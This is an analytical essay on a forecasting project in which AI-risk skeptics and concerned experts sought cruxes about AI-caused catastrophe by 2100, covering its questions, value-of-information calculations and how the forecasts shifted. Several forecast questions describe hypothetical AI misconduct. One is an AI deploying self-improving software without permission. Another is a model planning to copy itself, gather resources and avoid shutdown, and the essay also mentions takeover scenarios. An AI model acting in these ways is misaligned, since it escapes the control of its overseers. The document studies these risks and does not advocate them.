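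Most participants were reasonably happy with their opponents. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. These ratings do not measure whether the other side understood them, since people can enjoy a conversation in which they are misunderstood. FRI did not directly ask about this during the project, but some participants volunteered that the other side did not understand them.

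Lasting disagreement doesn't prove misunderstanding either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. Those scholars could run studies together, but FRI's participants had no experiment that could show who was right about 2100.

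Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement, weak participants and mutual misunderstanding "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" fits better. There is fairly good evidence that the skeptics had encountered the main arguments for AI risk and still rejected the concerned group's forecasts. There is weaker evidence that the concerned participants gave the opposing case the same attention, or that either group understood the other well enough to answer as its members would.

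## The forecasting questions, from first to last

FRI asked every participant the same question at the start and the end: "By 2100, will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" In between, it asked about 37 other events, nearly all with a deadline in 2030, and how each would change the participant's answer. FRI hoped these nearer-term questions would explain the disagreement about 2100, but most explained very little of it.

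### The question about 2100

An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. One skeptic worked out that reaching the output threshold would mean the economy shrank by more than 99% and at least 85% of humanity died, and so lowered their forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%.

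The Open Philanthropy panel's test for whether AI caused a catastrophe was broad, but the definition of a catastrophe was narrow. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would probably count. If an AI took power from every government but kept billions of people alive and productive, that would not count. It also would not count if all humans chose to become digital beings.

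### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and FRI also considered suggestions from AI experts in a separate project. Every two weeks, FRI picked about 11 of the most promising ideas and quickly turned them into questions for ten-minute "flash" forecasts, for a total of 33 questions. One was whether an AI would assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. Another was whether an AI, without being asked, would write "AI software that is better at writing AI software" and deploy it without permission. A third was about a language model that would "never describe violence in any way, for any input."

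FRI then wrote four in-depth questions, on which participants were to spend about an hour each:

- **Transformative growth:** by 2070, will world output in some year be more than 15% above its previous peak?
- **Escalating warning shots:** by 2030, will AI cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, and within three years another that kills 100,000 or does $10 billion of damage?
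- **US regulation:** by the end of 2030, will the federal government have adopted at least five of twelve policies that Luke Muehlhauser proposed on Open Philanthropy's website in April 2023?
- **ARC Evals:** by the end of 2030, will ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, or a similar project, conclude that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down?

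The table gives each group's median answers, with the concerned group first. The medians in a row may come from different people.

| Question | Chance that it happens | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Chance of catastrophe if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative growth | 43% / 2% | 26% / 0.5% | 19.75% / 0.1% |
| Escalating warning shots | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | 23.38% / 0.1% |
| US regulation | 36% / 50% | 18% / 0.1% | 27.77% / 0.14% |
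| ARC Evals | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.78% / 0.1% |

The groups disagreed most sharply about how likely very fast economic growth was. Every concerned participant gave it at least 15%, and no skeptic gave it more than 11.2%. But participants on the same side disagreed about whether it would be good or bad news. Vincent, a concerned participant, would have raised a forecast of catastrophe from 30% to 60% if such growth occurred, because an AI that can transform the economy can probably also destroy the world. Stella, also concerned, would have gone from about 10% to 1%, because the question's fine print excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth that fast would therefore show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

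### How much an answer is worth

For each crux, FRI asked for the probability that the event would happen, P(C), and the probability of catastrophe if it did, P(U|C). It already had each person's overall forecast, P(U). It did not ask for the probability of catastrophe if the event failed to happen, because the other three numbers determine it. The overall forecast has to equal the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each case is, so:

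P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happened she would raise her probability of catastrophe to 28%. If it does not happen, she must lower it to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, which is 15.7%.

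The value of information (VOI) is how much Alice expects the answer to improve her forecast. FRI calculated it from a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a forecaster should expect to score by saying *q* when the right probability is *p*:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The logarithms are to base 10. VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers:

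VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

For Alice, the move from 20% to 28% is worth 0.00797 and the move from 20% to 15.7% is worth 0.00267. Weighting these by 0.35 and 0.65 gives her crux a value of 0.0045. The best possible question would settle whether the catastrophe will happen, which is worth 0.217 to someone at 20%, so her crux has 2.1% of the maximum value.

Few of the real questions did better. Among those with a 2030 deadline, the concerned group's best question reached a median of 2.43% of the maximum and the skeptics' best reached 1.15%. Both were about people on the forecaster's own side changing their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and the skeptics' was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would go up to 5% or more. Rosenberg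 and colleagues suggest that participants treated such a change as a sign that persuasive new evidence had appeared, which is sensible. But it leaves open what that evidence would be, which FRI had set out to learn.

Six questions had no informational value for the median participant in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release.

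Some of this is unavoidable, because a skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of raising it to 1% or above. That possibility alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%. FRI also asked about each crux separately, so nobody knows how much participants would change their forecasts if several surprising things happened together.

### The crux that would close 5% of a gap

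The value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same approach to two people. It is their current disagreement minus the disagreement expected after they learn the answer, where disagreement is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The two usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so FRI used a compromise probability based on the geometric mean of their odds.

The ARC Evals question did best by this measure. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, either its flash or in-depth version would reduce disagreement more than any other question due by 2030. The project's best-known result, that this question would reduce disagreement by about 5%, comes from Blake and Yael, the pair in the middle of the ranking.

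Blake, a skeptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.20%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Blake's forecast would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, a gap of about 30.3 points. If they did not, the gap would be 19.2 points. The compromise probability that testers would find the abilities was 22.17%. Rosenberg and colleagues report an expected gap of 21.48 points, 5.35% smaller than the original gap.

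Weighting the two gaps directly gives about 21.7 points instead, a reduction of one point, or 4.5%. The 5.35% figure is correct on FRI's logarithmic scale, and the researchers seem to have applied it to percentage points by mistake. The error is small and does not affect the ranking of the questions.

In percentage points, the whole expected convergence comes from assuming that testers are less likely to find these abilities than Yael thought. A consistent forecaster cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because they would already have done so. With Yael's own probability of a finding, 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. If testers did find these abilities, Blake and Yael would end up further apart.

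Other participants would have moved in unexpected directions. Ume, one of the most worried, would have dropped from 60% to 3% after a positive finding, because Ume thought that nobody sensible would run such a test on a dangerous model, and that a model which openly showed these abilities would most likely be friendly. Some skeptics thought that testers might report a positive result after a weak or artificial demonstration. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also found the criteria confusing, and thought that on one reading the third would be much harder to meet than the others if the model needed specialized hardware. People who answered this question differently may have been imagining quite different events.

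### Where the forecasts ended

By the end of the project, the median skeptic had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The second change, a modest move toward the skeptics, depends on one participant, who had the concerned group's median forecast both times. If that participant had not moved, the median would have stayed at 25%. The participant explained the drop by saying that people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected.

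Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute three of the six changes to policy responses. One of the three was the median participant's. Another participant went from 60% to 30%, which accounted for more than half of the group's total drop, and cited growing public awareness as part of the reason. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which the original forecast had left out. The project could have prompted this rethinking as easily as the news could.

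Of the other three, one gave no reason, and one had found evidence that *Homo sapiens* was less deadly to other human species than feared. The third, the most worried participant, went from 65% to 55% and did credit the forum and the flash forecasts, which had drawn attention to futures where AI takes over without killing everyone at once. FRI's definition of a catastrophe excludes a takeover that leaves humanity alive, so this person had not necessarily become more hopeful.

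Five of the skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, although their median rose. One skeptic raised a forecast tenfold after estimating a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upward, and realizing that it was therefore already too low. Another doubled a forecast because most people's forecasts were higher.

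FRI had no control group that made the same forecasts over the same weeks without talking to the other side. GPT-4 had come out in March, and the project ended just as many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the danger of extinction. So nobody can separate the effects of the discussion and the news, and participants' own explanations are only a rough guide.

The groups' forecasts were much closer in a survey about the longer term. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median skeptic a 30% chance, that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people. The groups disagreed about when this might happen. The median probability of such an outcome before 2100 was 35% among concerned participants and 7.6% among skeptics. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was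 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among skeptics.

### How stable the answers were

FRI asked about three of the cruxes in both flash and in-depth versions, which gives a rough check on the forecasts. In the flash version of the warning-shots question, the median concerned participant put catastrophe at 37% if the disasters happened. The in-depth figure was 17%, which made the disasters seem mildly reassuring rather than alarming. FRI had clarified the wording, and the respondents may not have been the same people. But only seven or eight concerned participants gave usable answers each time, and the in-depth answers ran from 6% to 90%, so the median could easily change a lot between versions.

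The regulation forecasts changed even more. In the flash version, forecasters estimated the chance that at least four of Muehlhauser's twelve policies would be in effect by 2030, and the skeptics' median was 15%. The in-depth version raised the threshold to five, yet their median rose to 50%. All eleven skeptics answered both versions, so a change in who took part cannot explain the rise. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%, although only five of its members had answered the flash version. Political news during the project may have contributed, but the skeptics went from the lower median to the higher one on a question about ordinary American policy, which should have been easier to forecast than extinction.

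FRI discarded 13 of 647 sets of answers, about 2%. Six implied a negative chance of catastrophe if the crux did not happen, which is impossible, and the forecasters either declined to revise them or revised them without fixing the problem. The other seven implied a chance of exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible, but FRI considered it a mistake. Four of the 13 came from the question about superforecasters changing their minds, which ranked as the skeptics' best crux based on the answers of the seven skeptics who remained.

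FRI repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from its participants to test how much the rankings depended on chance. The concerned group's top few questions usually stayed near the top. Most of the skeptics' ranking was noise, although their best question ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws.

Consistent answers can still be bad predictions of how someone will react. The concerned participants mostly expected specific AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts. Within two months, some of them had lowered those forecasts because politicians and the public were paying attention. Rosenberg and colleagues point out this discrepancy. It is the project's most direct evidence that people may not update in 2030 as they said they would.

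### A crux settled in 2026

One flash question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. The median forecast was 10% among the concerned participants and 20% among the skeptics.

Less than three and a half years later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described related progress with Levent Alpöge, building on work by two other mathematicians. FRI's wording required a panel of Open Philanthropy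 researchers to agree that the key pieces of the solution came from prompting an AI, and the panel might have disagreed about that. But one solved problem from the list was enough, and in substance the answer to FRI's question is yes.

Both groups had thought this unlikely, but the skeptics were closer. The reverse happened on the 2022 tournament's question about the Mathematical Olympiad, where the experts were closer than the superforecasters. One ten-minute forecast by 17 people is a weak test of the two groups, but it does suggest that the skeptics' low estimates of catastrophe did not depend on expecting AI to be bad at mathematics.

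Their predicted reactions fit this. The median skeptic expected to be at 0.12% if AI solved one of these problems and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, which suggests that a solution would slightly reassure them. However, Rosenberg and colleagues list seven of the eight concerned forecasters as becoming more worried if it happened. That list has at least one error, since it shows all seven concerned forecasters becoming less worried if great powers went to war, while their median rises to 40% in that case. It is therefore uncertain whether AI's success in mathematics would make the concerned group more or less worried, but its median forecasts imply a small change.

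According to their own forecasts, the participants should disagree about 2100 nearly as much after the Navier–Stokes solution as before it. They may disagree less than that, because they were imagining a solution at any time before 2030, and it came in 2026 alongside many other advances that FRI had not asked them to consider together. A skeptic who has since moved to 2% would not be contradicting the earlier forecast, which covered only the effect of the solution itself.
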